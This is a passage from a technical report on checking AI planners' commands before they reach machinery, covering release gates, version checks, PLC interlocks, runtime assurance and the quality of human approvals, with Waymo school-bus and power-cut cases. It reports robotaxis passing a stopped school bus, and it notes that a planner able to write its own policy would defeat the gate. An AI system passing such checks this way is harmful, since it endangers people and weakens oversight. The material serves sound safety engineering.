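- **Modify:** the gate substitutes the nearest command that satisfies the constraints, such as 1 metre per second instead of 1.2 for the warehouse robot.
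- **Block:** nothing moves.
- **Fall back:** another action replaces the proposed one, such as a controlled stop.
- **Escalate:** a person decides.

Modifying a command works for quantities such as speed, but not for RESUME on a paused line, which has no slightly safer version. A modified command should pass the gate again, as it does in D'Agati and colleagues' design, because a slower movement, for example, lasts longer and may meet different conditions.

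Or's scheme returns "allow" only if all seven checks pass. The instruction must be acceptable, the state estimate reliable, the movement physically feasible and the timing right. The site's rules must permit the action, a fallback must exist, and the decision must leave a usable record. Strong evidence on one check can't compensate for failure on another.

The gate has to sit outside the component that proposes the action, mainly because the two would otherwise share mistakes. If a planner chooses a blocked aisle because its map is out of date, checking the choice against the same map won't catch the error. Anyone who took over the planner would also control the check. D'Agati and colleagues therefore let the operator attach mandatory conditions to each type of action on a server, where the planner can't remove them. This protection fails if the planner can write to the policy or the context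 store, and it covers only commands that pass through the gate.

### A command that carries its conditions

D'Agati and colleagues make a second check possible by replacing the bare command with an intent, a request that includes the assumptions behind the command. An intent specifies the action, its target, its priority and the time of the decision. It also lists preconditions, such as "line in RUN mode" and "gripper open", and sets two time limits. The freshness window limits how old the decision can be when the gate first examines it, and the deadline limits how old it can be at release.

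The two limits make sense once the execution gap is divided into separate moments. The times below are invented, though the last few milliseconds are typical of the experiments. The freshness window is 2 seconds and the deadline is 30 seconds.

| Time | Moment | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Decision | The planner assumes RUN and an open gripper |
| 1 s | Validation | The gate finds the intent fresh and both conditions true |
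| 21 s | Confirmation | The operator approves |
| 21.005 s | Last check | The gate tests age and conditions again |
| 21.007 s | Release | The command leaves for the PLC |
| 21.015 s | Effect | The PLC executes RESUME in its scan |

If someone pauses the line at 12 seconds and leaves it paused, the condition is false at the last check and the command is not sent. A pause at 21.006 seconds comes too late for that check, so the belt starts on a paused line unless the PLC itself rejects the command.

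If the planner's clock and the gate's clock may differ by up to ε, the gate has to refuse anything older than the age limit minus ε. With ε = 0.1 seconds, the maximum age here is 29.9 seconds. The gate can't verify ε, so somebody has to measure it. D'Agati and colleagues set ε to zero in their experiments, which was harmless because the decisions were tens of milliseconds old and the limits were seconds long.

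### A pause that somebody sets and undoes

Suppose the operator pauses the line at 12 seconds, reaches in to free a part and resumes at 17 seconds. At the last check the line is in RUN mode and the gripper is open, so both conditions hold. But the planner made its decision before the line stopped and the operator reached in.

A version number can reveal that the line was paused and resumed after validation, which a check of current conditions would miss. The context store raises the number whenever the line mode changes, so if validation recorded version 41, the pause makes it 42 and the resumption 43. The last check finds 43 instead of 41 and refuses the action, although the mode is the same as before. Whether to refuse in this case is a policy decision for the site. D'Agati and colleagues compare the case to a guard door that someone opens and closes while a command waits.

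The comparison detects only changes made after validation. If the gate validated the proposal after the operator confirmed it, the comparison would miss the pause at 12 seconds. A site that wants this protection should therefore validate the proposal before showing it to the operator. Even then, the comparison would miss a pause that someone undoes during the first second, while the model is still computing.

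### Where the last check runs

The PLC holds the original line mode, and the context store holds only a copy. Any check on the copy leaves an interval in which the original can change without the check detecting it. A faster gate shortens this interval but can't remove it.

One improvement is an atomic commit, in which the store tests the version and records the authorisation in a single operation. No change can happen between the test and the record, and an auditor can later tell whether a pause came before or after the authorisation. But the command still has to travel to the PLC, so an interval remains between the check and the action.

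To remove the interval between the last check and the action, the PLC has to make that check itself, in the scan that starts the motor. It can test the conditions with an ordinary interlock, or it can use a version-conditional command, which carries the version number that the gate read and is executed only if the PLC's own number is still the same. The PLC can then refuse a planner's command if the line has changed, even if the planner never communicates with the PLC.

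| Last check | Pause before the check | Pause after the check | Pause undone before the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache that nobody refreshes | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Store, conditions only | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Store, conditions and version | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Atomic commit with version | Caught | Missed, but detectable later | Caught |
| PLC interlock | Caught | No interval | Missed |
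| PLC, version-conditional | Caught | No interval | Caught |

For the two store checks and the commit, "before" means that the pause has already reached the store.

The version-conditional command works only if the PLC alone changes the line mode, the version advances at every relevant change, and the copy in the store carries each value together with its version. The PLC must also check and start in the same scan, and it must never reuse a version number while an old command could still carry it, even after a restart. The program that D'Agati and colleagues wrote doesn't meet this last requirement beyond a single run, because its counter restarts at zero and overflows after about 327 seconds.

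The PLC also can't directly check data that another system controls. If the restart depends on the current production order, which belongs to the manufacturing execution system, the PLC has only a copy, and the order can still change between the check and the restart.

### What the experiments found

D'Agati and colleagues tested their gate, XAIR, on six configurations and on OpenPLC, a software PLC. The configurations ranged from a single server to two sites on a wide-area link, and included a local Wi-Fi network. The researchers count a Raspberry Pi 4 and a similar board with a different type of processor as one configuration. In the main test-bed, each component ran in its own container on one server, with an artificial network delay between them. They compared the gate with direct release, a check of age alone, several kinds of cache, the general-purpose policy engine Open Policy Agent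 and a controller interlock.

The researchers set up each trial so that they knew in advance whether the command should be released, for example by pausing the line after creating a RESUME. They counted the outdated commands that got through and the valid ones that the gate refused. When the line was paused before release, direct release and the age check let every outdated RESUME through. XAIR let none through, as long as the intent included the line mode as a condition or the operator had made that condition mandatory.

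A recheck in the store caught every pause that reached the store before the recheck ran. There were 1 to 2 ms between the recheck and release in the main test-bed, and about 4 ms on the small boards. When somebody undid the pause before the recheck, gates that tested only conditions released all 250 commands, while gates that checked version numbers released none. The policy engine did just as well once it received the version numbers, so a site can get this protection without XAIR.

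The table shows results from the main test-bed, which rechecked the approval in the store before release. Results were much worse when the PLC owned the line mode and changes to the mode reached the store late.

| Command to the controller | Started a paused line | Started after an undone pause |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| With interlock | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
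| Version-conditional | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The zeros confirm that the software follows its design, as D'Agati and colleagues note, because a command that the PLC checks in the same scan can't act on a mode the PLC hasn't seen. The 567 isn't an accident rate, because the researchers chose when to pause. The length and timing of the dangerous interval are more transferable results. In the main test-bed, at least half of the pauses written 6 to 16 ms after submission failed to stop the command. The same was true at 20 to 40 ms on the Wi-Fi network, and from 160 ms to 200 ms, the longest delay tested, on the wide-area link.

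Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone pauses the line 20 times in an eight-hour shift, at random moments, and that the line restarts 1,000 times a month. If a RESUME waits 20 seconds on a screen and isn't checked again, a pause will occur during the wait in about 1.4% of restarts, or 14 times a month. If a recheck reduces the gap to 20 ms, a pause will fall within it about once in 72,000 restarts, or once in six years. On these numbers, rechecking at all matters far more than moving the check into the PLC. But pauses probably aren't random. People press pause when they see the belt about to start on a jam, and the last milliseconds then matter more than this calculation suggests.

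The main test-bed had five independent series of trials, and most other configurations had only one. Nobody has yet tested the design on a plant network with a physical PLC. The gate ran as a single process with no backup. When it restarts, it loses its records of pending commands and then refuses those commands.

### The price of a version number

A version check also refuses valid commands, because the number may change for reasons that don't matter. If the updates that advance the version arrive at random at a rate λ, and the time between reading the version and comparing it is Δ, the gate revokes a valid command with probability

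P = 1 − exp(−λΔ).

A global version advances whenever anything in the store changes, which might be 100 times a second. With a gap of 5 ms, λΔ is then 0.5 and the gate revokes about 39% of valid commands. If the version covers only the values the command depends on, and one of them changes every 10 seconds, λΔ is 0.0005 and the gate revokes about 0.05%. If updates come at regular intervals, the probability of revocation is λΔ, up to a maximum of 1, which gives 50% in the first case.

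The measurements broadly fit the formula. In the main test-bed, checking a global version revoked 12% of valid commands at 20 updates a second and 64% at 100. On the slower boards, it revoked 95% to 99% at 100 updates a second. The better form of the formula came within 7 percentage points of the measured rate on most configurations, and within 13 on the boards, usually too low. Checking a version limited to the relevant values revoked no valid commands, since the updates in that test were to other fields or left the values unchanged.

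If validation comes before a 20-second wait for the operator, Δ in the formula is 20 seconds instead of 5 ms. If a relevant value changes every 10 seconds on average, about 86% of valid commands are then revoked. A site that wants to detect an undone pause during the wait has to choose its version very narrowly.

Even a version limited to relevant values is too broad for a reading that fluctuates constantly. D'Agati and colleagues replayed a recording from a hydraulic test rig to test commands that required the pressure to stay below a threshold. The pressure never crossed the threshold, but the gate revoked 37% of the commands because the value changed in almost every message. With a version that advances only when a condition becomes true or false, the gate revoked none and still caught the pauses that had been undone.

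Such versions add work for the store, which has to evaluate every registered condition that an update touches. With 10 conditions, the store kept up with 100 updates a second. With 10,000, it handled 5 to 11 a second, depending on how it organised the data, and the median update took 93 to 206 ms. A pause waits in the same queue, so a store with too many registered conditions may process it too late.

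The same choice of what the version should cover arises in the PLC. When one version covered three fast signals as well as the line mode, between 37% and 100% of valid commands never ran. The controller executed all 800 valid commands at each update rate when the version covered only the line mode.

Processing power was less of a constraint. XAIR checked 148 to 168 intents a second on one core of a small board, taking about 6 ms for each, and more than 900 a second on reserved server cores. Both rates are far higher than that of a language model that proposes one action a second.

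### How long an approval keeps

A site still has to choose the freshness window and the deadline, and the right values depend on how fast the plant changes. D'Agati and colleagues studied the event log of a job shop, a factory that makes varied parts on shared machines. Under 1% of decisions made at random times while a machine was idle were outdated after a minute. Of decisions made at the moment a machine became idle, 14% were outdated after a minute and 43% after an hour. A planner that proposes a restart as soon as the line stops resembles the second case. The log comes from one plant, so the rates may not hold elsewhere.

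For gradually changing values, a gate can estimate the limit from the readings. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, divide the distance to the threshold by the average recent change per step:

horizon = margin ÷ recent change per step.

Suppose the gripper needs at least 5.0 bar, the gauge shows 5.4 bar, and the pressure has recently been changing by 0.02 bar per second. The approval is then estimated to stay valid for 20 seconds. If the command would take longer than that to arrive, the gate uses a fallback.

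Shraga and colleagues tested the idea on recordings from five simulated systems, including a wireless sensor network and a program that assigns jobs to servers. They took actions that a fixed rule had correctly approved and applied the same rule again eight control steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals no longer held. With the estimated horizon, this fell to between 0% and 1.8%. A gate can also lower this rate by refusing more commands, but average performance stayed the same in the one system where they examined this. Control steps differ in length between systems, so the percentages don't correspond to a fixed delay in seconds.

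The estimate can be wrong, since a burst hose can make the pressure drop faster than its recent behaviour suggests. It also doesn't help with the line mode, because a line is either paused or not. There is no margin to measure, so only a fresh check or a version will detect the change.

### Runtime assurance: a verified controller takes over

All these checks end when the belt starts, so they cannot catch a gripper that slips or a robot that drifts off its path afterwards. Runtime assurance covers this later period by monitoring the system while it moves and switching to a simpler controller when the system approaches a limit.

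The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented in 1998 for upgrading control software safely while the plant keeps running. An advanced controller that is not fully verified normally drives the machine. A simple, verified controller stands by, and a decision module switches to it when necessary. *GURU* (2026), which describes AI agents for engineering work, traces the pattern's spread into flight control and spacecraft. It also applies the pattern at a higher level, with learned agents proposing, a validated solver as the fallback and a rules engine between them.

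For aircraft, the design has its own standard. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), mainly for drones. It uses the following parts:

1. The complex function is the unverified part, for example a learned autopilot.
2. An input manager checks incoming data for plausibility and consistency before the other parts use them.
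3. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the complex function's output or both with set limits.
4. A recovery function produces outputs meant to keep the aircraft in a safe state.
5. A switch passes on the output of either the complex function or the recovery function, as the monitor selects.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit, so ASTM distinguishes the limit from an earlier trigger threshold. Suppose the warehouse robot must never come closer than 0.2 metres to an obstacle. At 1.2 metres per second it needs 0.75 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch to braking while at least 0.95 metres remain. If the monitor runs every 50 ms, the robot may travel another 0.06 metres between two checks, which raises the threshold to 1.01 metres. ASTM counts any breach of the limit as a failure of the runtime assurance system. The monitor may return control to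 the complex function once that function behaves acceptably again.

The standard lets a designer omit the usual design evidence for the complex function and change that function after certification with less rework, but the other four parts need that evidence, at a level set by a safety assessment. According to ASTM, a person may also serve as the complex function, or as the recovery function but only if there is time to react.

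Runtime assurance also has drawbacks. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that Simplex limits the system to the safe controller's certified region, the set of states from which that controller can provably recover. If engineers can prove safe braking only up to 1 metre per second, the planner can't use 1.2, even if the robot would stop in time. Safety filters, an alternative that slightly corrects each command instead of switching controllers, can cause chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands.

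The backup also has to differ from the controller it replaces. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues that running several copies doesn't protect against design faults, because the copies share them, and recommends different algorithms or types of sensor. A verified controller that relies on the same out-of-date map as the planner can brake too late. The monitor also depends on work done beforehand. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) expects testing to supply the monitor's thresholds and verification to supply the properties it enforces.

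Runtime assurance wouldn't have stopped the conveyor from restarting on a paused line. The belt would run at its normal speed and the robot would stay within its limits, so nothing would trigger the monitor. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in cars, where existing systems mostly prevent collisions and departures from the road, and rarely check whether a high-level command still lets the car complete its route or avoid a restricted area. A gate can make that check before release, and D'Agati and colleagues expect theirs to run upstream of a runtime assurance system.

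### Zero trust where refusal has physical effects

Zero-trust systems also recheck permission, but for security. In NIST's architecture, a policy engine grants or withdraws access based on identity, device health and behaviour, and enforcement points on the network carry out its decisions. Refusing a suspicious laptop in an office delays someone a little, but Lotto and colleagues identify three assumptions that are no longer safe to make when the device controls machinery.

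A late answer to an approval check can disturb the physical system. In a power grid simulated by Lotto and colleagues, the same commands took effect either 0.1 to 0.2 seconds or 0.4 to 0.6 seconds after the decision. The longer delay raised the average peak deviation in grid frequency from 0.028 to 0.042 Hz and the average settling time from 0.08 to 0.23 seconds. No run came near the simulation's 1.5 Hz limit, so the effect was measurable but not dangerous here. Lotto and colleagues conclude that each critical operation needs its own time limit, with a local decision or a contingency approved in advance for cases that can't wait.

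A machine that loses its policy server can work from stored permissions for a while, but only if each one specifies which component is responsible, what evidence it accepts, what it covers, how long it lasts and what cancels it. If the assembly station lost its server, its release check could refuse restarts after a jam but, for another ten minutes, keep allowing restarts after a wait for parts. The emergency stop wouldn't depend on the server. Stored permissions should never allow more than the normal ones, or an attacker could get extra permissions by disconnecting the server.

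The third concerns harm from the restriction itself. Lotto and colleagues replace the choice between access and no access with five modes.

| Mode | What the device may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Everything that policy allows |
| Guarded | Limited commands, with extra checks on its readings |
| Observation-only | Send readings to people, but no commands |
| Safe-local | Run a predefined local function, with remote commands off or tightly limited |
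| Isolated | Nothing, except protected recovery |

A more restrictive mode can be less safe. The researchers simulated 8,000 decisions at each of three levels of electricity demand. Restricting generators' remote commands led to 15, 18 and 23 violations of hard limits, while applying the same requests without restrictions led to none. In each violation at the highest demand, there was a surplus of power and at least one generator was in Safe-local mode, holding its previous output. Keeping the last approved value can be wrong once demand has changed.

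The design first discards every response that breaks a hard physical limit, then ranks the rest by remaining security risk, lost performance, harm from the restriction and switching cost. The evidence for the ranking is weak. An estimate of static harm changed none of the decisions. Adding an estimate of short-term grid behaviour changed 92 of 8,000 decisions, of which 40 turned out better, 49 worse and three the same. The simulations give stronger support to the warning that restrictions can do harm than to this way of choosing among them.

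### When a gate should not fail closed

A gate fails closed if it refuses the action whenever it can't complete the check. XAIR refuses an intent if a condition refers to a value that doesn't exist, compares a number with a word or takes too long to evaluate. If the context store is unreachable, XAIR refuses everything that starts or increases movement. This is the right default for a restart.

The same default would be dangerous for a stop. In D'Agati and colleagues' design, the operator's policy assigns each type of action to a class, and the gate releases anything in the stop class after checking only its format. The planner can't choose the class, so it can't label a restart as a stop. Emergency stops bypass the gate and keep their own safety-rated circuit.

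A stop also has to cancel commands already on their way to the gate. XAIR records the time of each stop and rejects any command for the same machine that the planner decided on before then. In tests without this rule, 238 of 330 restarts left the gate after a stop had gone out, compared with none when the rule was applied. The rule doesn't affect a restart that has already left the gate. Commands must also be classified correctly, because an unclassified stop has to pass every check and a restart in the stop class skips them all.

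Systems that can't safely stand still need a declared fallback instead of a plain refusal, and the grid simulation shows that designers should test that fallback under changing conditions. Designers should also set the freshness window from measured network delays, including long ones. When D'Agati and colleagues made the delay longer than the window, the gate rejected valid commands as too old, much as if an attacker had cut the connection.

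The gate should show the operator which condition failed, so that people don't respond to repeated refusals by bypassing it at the drive's keypad. The site should rehearse a failure by disconnecting the context store during a planned stoppage. The gate should then refuse the restart and display a readable reason, and every stop button should still work.

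## Making human approval an actual decision

A release check can show that an operator confirmed a restart, but not that the operator looked at the belt first. A confirmation is a decision only if the operator could have answered differently and had some way of finding out which answer was right. The operator therefore needs time, relevant evidence and information about where it came from, a real option to refuse, competence, and knowledge of what happens if nobody answers, and a site can test for each of these.

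| What the approver needs | At the assembly station | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to look along the belt | Compare answer times with the time the screen takes to read |
| Evidence and its origin | A current picture of the belt, with camera and time, beside the planner's summary | Hide the summary and see whether the operator can still decide |
| A real option to refuse | A refuse button as easy to reach as the confirm button | Ask what happened to the last people who refused |
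| Competence | Knowing what a jam looks like and what the robot does next | Stage a jam |
| Knowledge of the default | A note that the belt stays stopped if nobody answers | Ask the operators |

Answer times are the easiest first check on whether operators read the screen before confirming. If the screen takes five seconds to read and half of the confirmations arrive within one second, operators are often confirming without reading. Long answer times are weaker evidence of reading, because the operator may have been away from the screen.

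### A wrong answer in Austin

A recent case from road traffic shows how an approval can go wrong when a person does answer. Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis. When a car's software can't resolve a question, the car contacts a remote assistance agent, a person in an office who gives it information or advice. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the agents respond to requests from the cars and do not monitor them for problems.

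The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same, but there was no crash.

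The NTSB published this preliminary account on 3 March 2026. The agency has not determined the probable cause and lists the case as ongoing in *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. Philip Koopman, a researcher on self-driving car safety, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The preliminary account does not include what the agent could see, how long the answer took or the software's level of confidence. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing vehicles prompted the car to ask, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

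An earlier fault had the same result without any human answer. Waymo reported to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that a software release of August 2025 made some cars that had stopped for a school bus determine that they were in its way and drive on to clear the road (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo knew of 12 citations from this fault and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, before the January case.

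On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the known violations happened after the company had called the fix complete. The regulator will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had improved the cars' behaviour considerably and had received no citations since March. Neither the regulator's announcement nor Waymo's reply shows how much the agents' answers contributed.

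### How the question was put

The car's question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and a "No" released the car. An agent who thought the vehicle was a city bus and an agent who missed the flashing lights would both have answered "No".

Which answer lets the car proceed matters more. An agent who doesn't notice the signals naturally answers "No", so failing to see the danger gave the car permission to drive. A safer request would ask the agent to confirm that the red lights are off and the stop arms folded. An agent with a poor picture couldn't honestly confirm that, so the car would stay where it is. The request should also offer "can't tell" as an answer and state that the car will pass the bus if the agent confirms. The NTSB's account doesn't show whether Waymo's screen already included either of these.

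Operators at the assembly station face the same problem. If the screen asks whether there is a jam, an operator who can see only half the belt may answer "No". If it asks the operator to confirm that the whole belt is clear, the same operator has a reason to walk over and check the rest.

### Should the car have trusted its own evidence?

The car had stopped, so its software evidently gave some weight to the possibility that the signals were active. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it put the probability at 90% and that agents get this kind of question wrong 5% of the time, whichever answer is right. The odds after a "No" are then

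(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.47,

which is a probability of about 32% that the signals are still active. If the software had been undecided, at 50%, the probability after the "No" would be 5%. Both are far too high for driving past children. To bring 90% down below 1%, agents would have to be wrong less than about once in 900 answers.

Given these numbers, the car should have stayed where it was. The objection is that a car that overrules every answer it disagrees with has little reason to ask. Its software may mistake a reflection for a flashing light, and then only a person can get it moving again. The formula also assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent of the car's. If low sun washes out the camera image, both may miss the same lights.

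Waiting unnecessarily for a bus to leave takes perhaps a minute and is less serious than passing it wrongly. The car can therefore accept any answer that keeps it stopped, but treat an answer that lets it go as one piece of evidence among others. If its own estimate still points to active signals, it can ask again, ask someone else, or wait for the bus to retract its stop arms.

Waymo says its cars can already reject an agent's suggestion. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies he questioned in 2026 gave similar assurances, and concludes that the Austin case casts doubt on them. The doubt is reasonable, although one case can't show how often the cars reject bad advice.

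It also matters what the car checks before it follows advice. In a letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the company Motional explains that its agents approve or amend a plan while the car is stopped or moving slowly. The car then checks its surroundings again just before it acts, and doesn't proceed if, for example, something is in its path. This serves the same purpose as the last check before release from the conveyor. But a check only for obstacles would not have stopped the car in Austin, because the lane beside the bus was open even though the car was not allowed to pass.

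### What experiments show about automation bias

It isn't known whether the agent in Austin relied too much on anything the car had shown. Automation bias is still a main reason to doubt routine approvals. Psychologists, who have studied it since the 1990s, distinguish omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, from commission errors, in which they follow a machine's wrong advice.

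In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half had an automated aid that was usually right, and the other instruments were always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time.

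Professionals can also act on false automated warnings. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots in a simulator received a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine instruments looked normal. All the pilots who received the warning shut the engine down. Afterwards, about two thirds of them falsely remembered seeing other signs of a fire.

The effect persists with newer tools. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong.

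| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong in more than half of the cases with a bad suggestion.

In a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. All had taken a course on using AI that covered its limits, and they were free to ignore the advice. Half could consult advice without planted errors, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73%.

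These studies don't give an error rate for a conveyor. All of them took place in simulators or test sessions, and the researchers planted errors far more often than a good planner would make them. Rarer errors are probably harder to catch. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching simulated luggage pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in a hundred did.

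People also miss more of an automatic system's failures when its reliability stays constant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines. Volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed the same throughout, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. The problem mostly disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only task, which is a good reason not to give the person who approves restarts other tasks at the same time.

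### Approval rates in software agents

Figures on everyday approvals exist mainly for software. Coding programs that use a language model often ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding program approve 93% of these requests.

An approval rate doesn't show what share of bad proposals people stop, which is the useful number. Suppose ten of a thousand proposals are bad. A careful approver who refuses exactly those ten approves 99%, but so does one who refuses ten at random and lets nearly all the bad ones through.

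In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns against 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop).

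The percentages don't carry over to physical systems. A programmer usually sees the complete command, can often undo its effect, and suffers personally if it goes wrong. An operator who approves a restart sees a partial picture of the belt, can't undo an injury, and may be putting someone else's hand at risk. On the other hand, industrial operators have training and legal duties that most programmers lack. Still, after hundreds of harmless requests, operators probably start to answer without reading, as programmers do, and many probably switch the requests off when they can.

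### How many people it takes

An approver with good evidence and a well-worded question still needs time to decide, and the time available depends on how many requests are waiting. Suppose each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 asks for help once an hour, and an answer takes 30 seconds on average. Answering every request takes 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep 8.3 people fully busy. Ten approvers would each be busy 83% of the time.

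Requests come in clusters, however. If they arrive at random and the answers vary randomly in length, standard queueing theory gives

average wait = share of requests that have to wait ÷ (capacity − demand).

The ten agents can answer 1,200 requests an hour, 200 more than they receive. About 49% of requests arrive when every agent is busy, so the average wait is 0.49 / 200 of an hour, or 9 seconds. That average includes requests answered at once. Those that have to wait are answered after 18 seconds on average.

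| Requests an hour | Agents | Share that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 49% | 9 s |
| 1,050 | 10 | 60% | 14 s |
| 3,000 | 10 | Soon all | Keeps growing at first |
| 3,000 | 27 | 60% | 9 s |

If requests triple, they exceed capacity by 1,800 an hour, and the backlog starts to grow at that rate. Because a waiting car sends no new requests, the backlog in this example levels off when about 600 of the 1,000 cars are standing still, each for half an hour per request. If the surge ends after 55 minutes, the agents need about another 80 minutes to clear the queue. Keeping the average wait at 9 seconds during the surge would take 27 agents, and a company that employed them all year would be paying most of them to be idle.

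### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they may proceed, and they wait until someone answers. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission.

Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but Waymo's cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 PM requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM. The filing doesn't explain the timing, though the sun set in San Francisco a little before five that day.

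Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. The company counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on autonomously, and staff or others had to collect the rest. Emergency workers moved two cars by hand. Waymo points out that the count overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights because it includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The filing confirms the mechanism in the example but not its scale, because it omits the peak number of requests and the response times.

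The calculation for normal days assumes that requests are independent, so it fails in a power cut, when hundreds of cars send the same request at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) criticises treating each car as independent of the others, and notes that some stranded robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. An agent who frees one car may achieve nothing if the car in front is still waiting.

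Outsiders can't repeat the calculation for a real fleet because they don't know how often the vehicles request human help. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 Waymo vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each, but all seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their vehicles make these requests.

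That office also criticises slow connections. Waymo's signals take 150 milliseconds one way to its American agents and 250 to those in the Philippines. The 300-millisecond figure the office cites as dangerous comes from research on remote driving, in which a person steers the car. For a stationary car waiting for an answer, even a ten-second queue matters far more than a tenth of a second of connection delay. That delay would matter if an agent's picture were out of date when the car moved, which is a reason for the car to look again before moving.

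The power cut also shows why approvers and designers need to know what happens when nobody answers. A car that stands still while it waits for an answer can block a junction or an ambulance. On 1 March 2026, after a mass shooting in Austin, a Waymo car was stopped across a road in the middle of a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. A police officer reached the company by scanning a code on the car, got in and drove it away. The episode lasted under three minutes, the ambulance took another route, and the city's police said there were no serious consequences.

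### Test cases, second approvers and larger approvals

A site can add proposals that are known to be bad to the approval queue and count how many the approvers stop. Airport security does this by adding images of fictional weapons to luggage scans. This measures how often approvers catch bad proposals, which approval rates don't show. It also makes bad proposals less rare, which should help approvers notice real ones. The estimate is imprecise when there are few test cases. If approvers stop 18 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 68% and 99%.

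Tests also add delay. In the fleet example, adding one test for every twenty requests raises the average wait from 9 to 14 seconds because the agents have little spare capacity. The gate must discard the answer to a test so that a careless "yes" never moves anything. Operators should take the same action after every refusal, whether or not the request was real, so that they don't learn to dismiss a strange request as probably a test.

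A second approver reduces risk less when both people rely on the same camera. Suppose each misses 10% of dangerous restarts. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. But if the camera doesn't show the hand on the belt in 5% of dangerous cases, neither person can catch those. If each still misses 10% overall and their other mistakes are independent, about 5.3% get past both. The second approver then roughly halves the risk instead of cutting it to a tenth. Placing the second approver at the belt would reduce the risk more than having them watch the same screen.

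People may also rely on each other. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared pairs with individuals in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) and found that pairs missed unannounced problems and followed wrong advice as often as individuals did. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but not less likely to miss problems. If a site uses two approvers, they should answer without seeing each other's choice. In the fleet example, a second approver doubles the work, so the fleet would need at least 17 agents instead of ten, and a few more to keep waits short.

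Measuring approvers' performance can improve or worsen their decisions. In a separate experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. May Mobility, another company in the senator's inquiry, keeps a database of agents' answers, turns poor ones into training simulations and counsels the agents who gave them. It also requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Motional's letter lists the time taken to resolve a request among the company's performance measures. Measuring speed rewards quick approval unless the company gives equal credit for a well-founded refusal, and Motional doesn't say in the letter whether it does.

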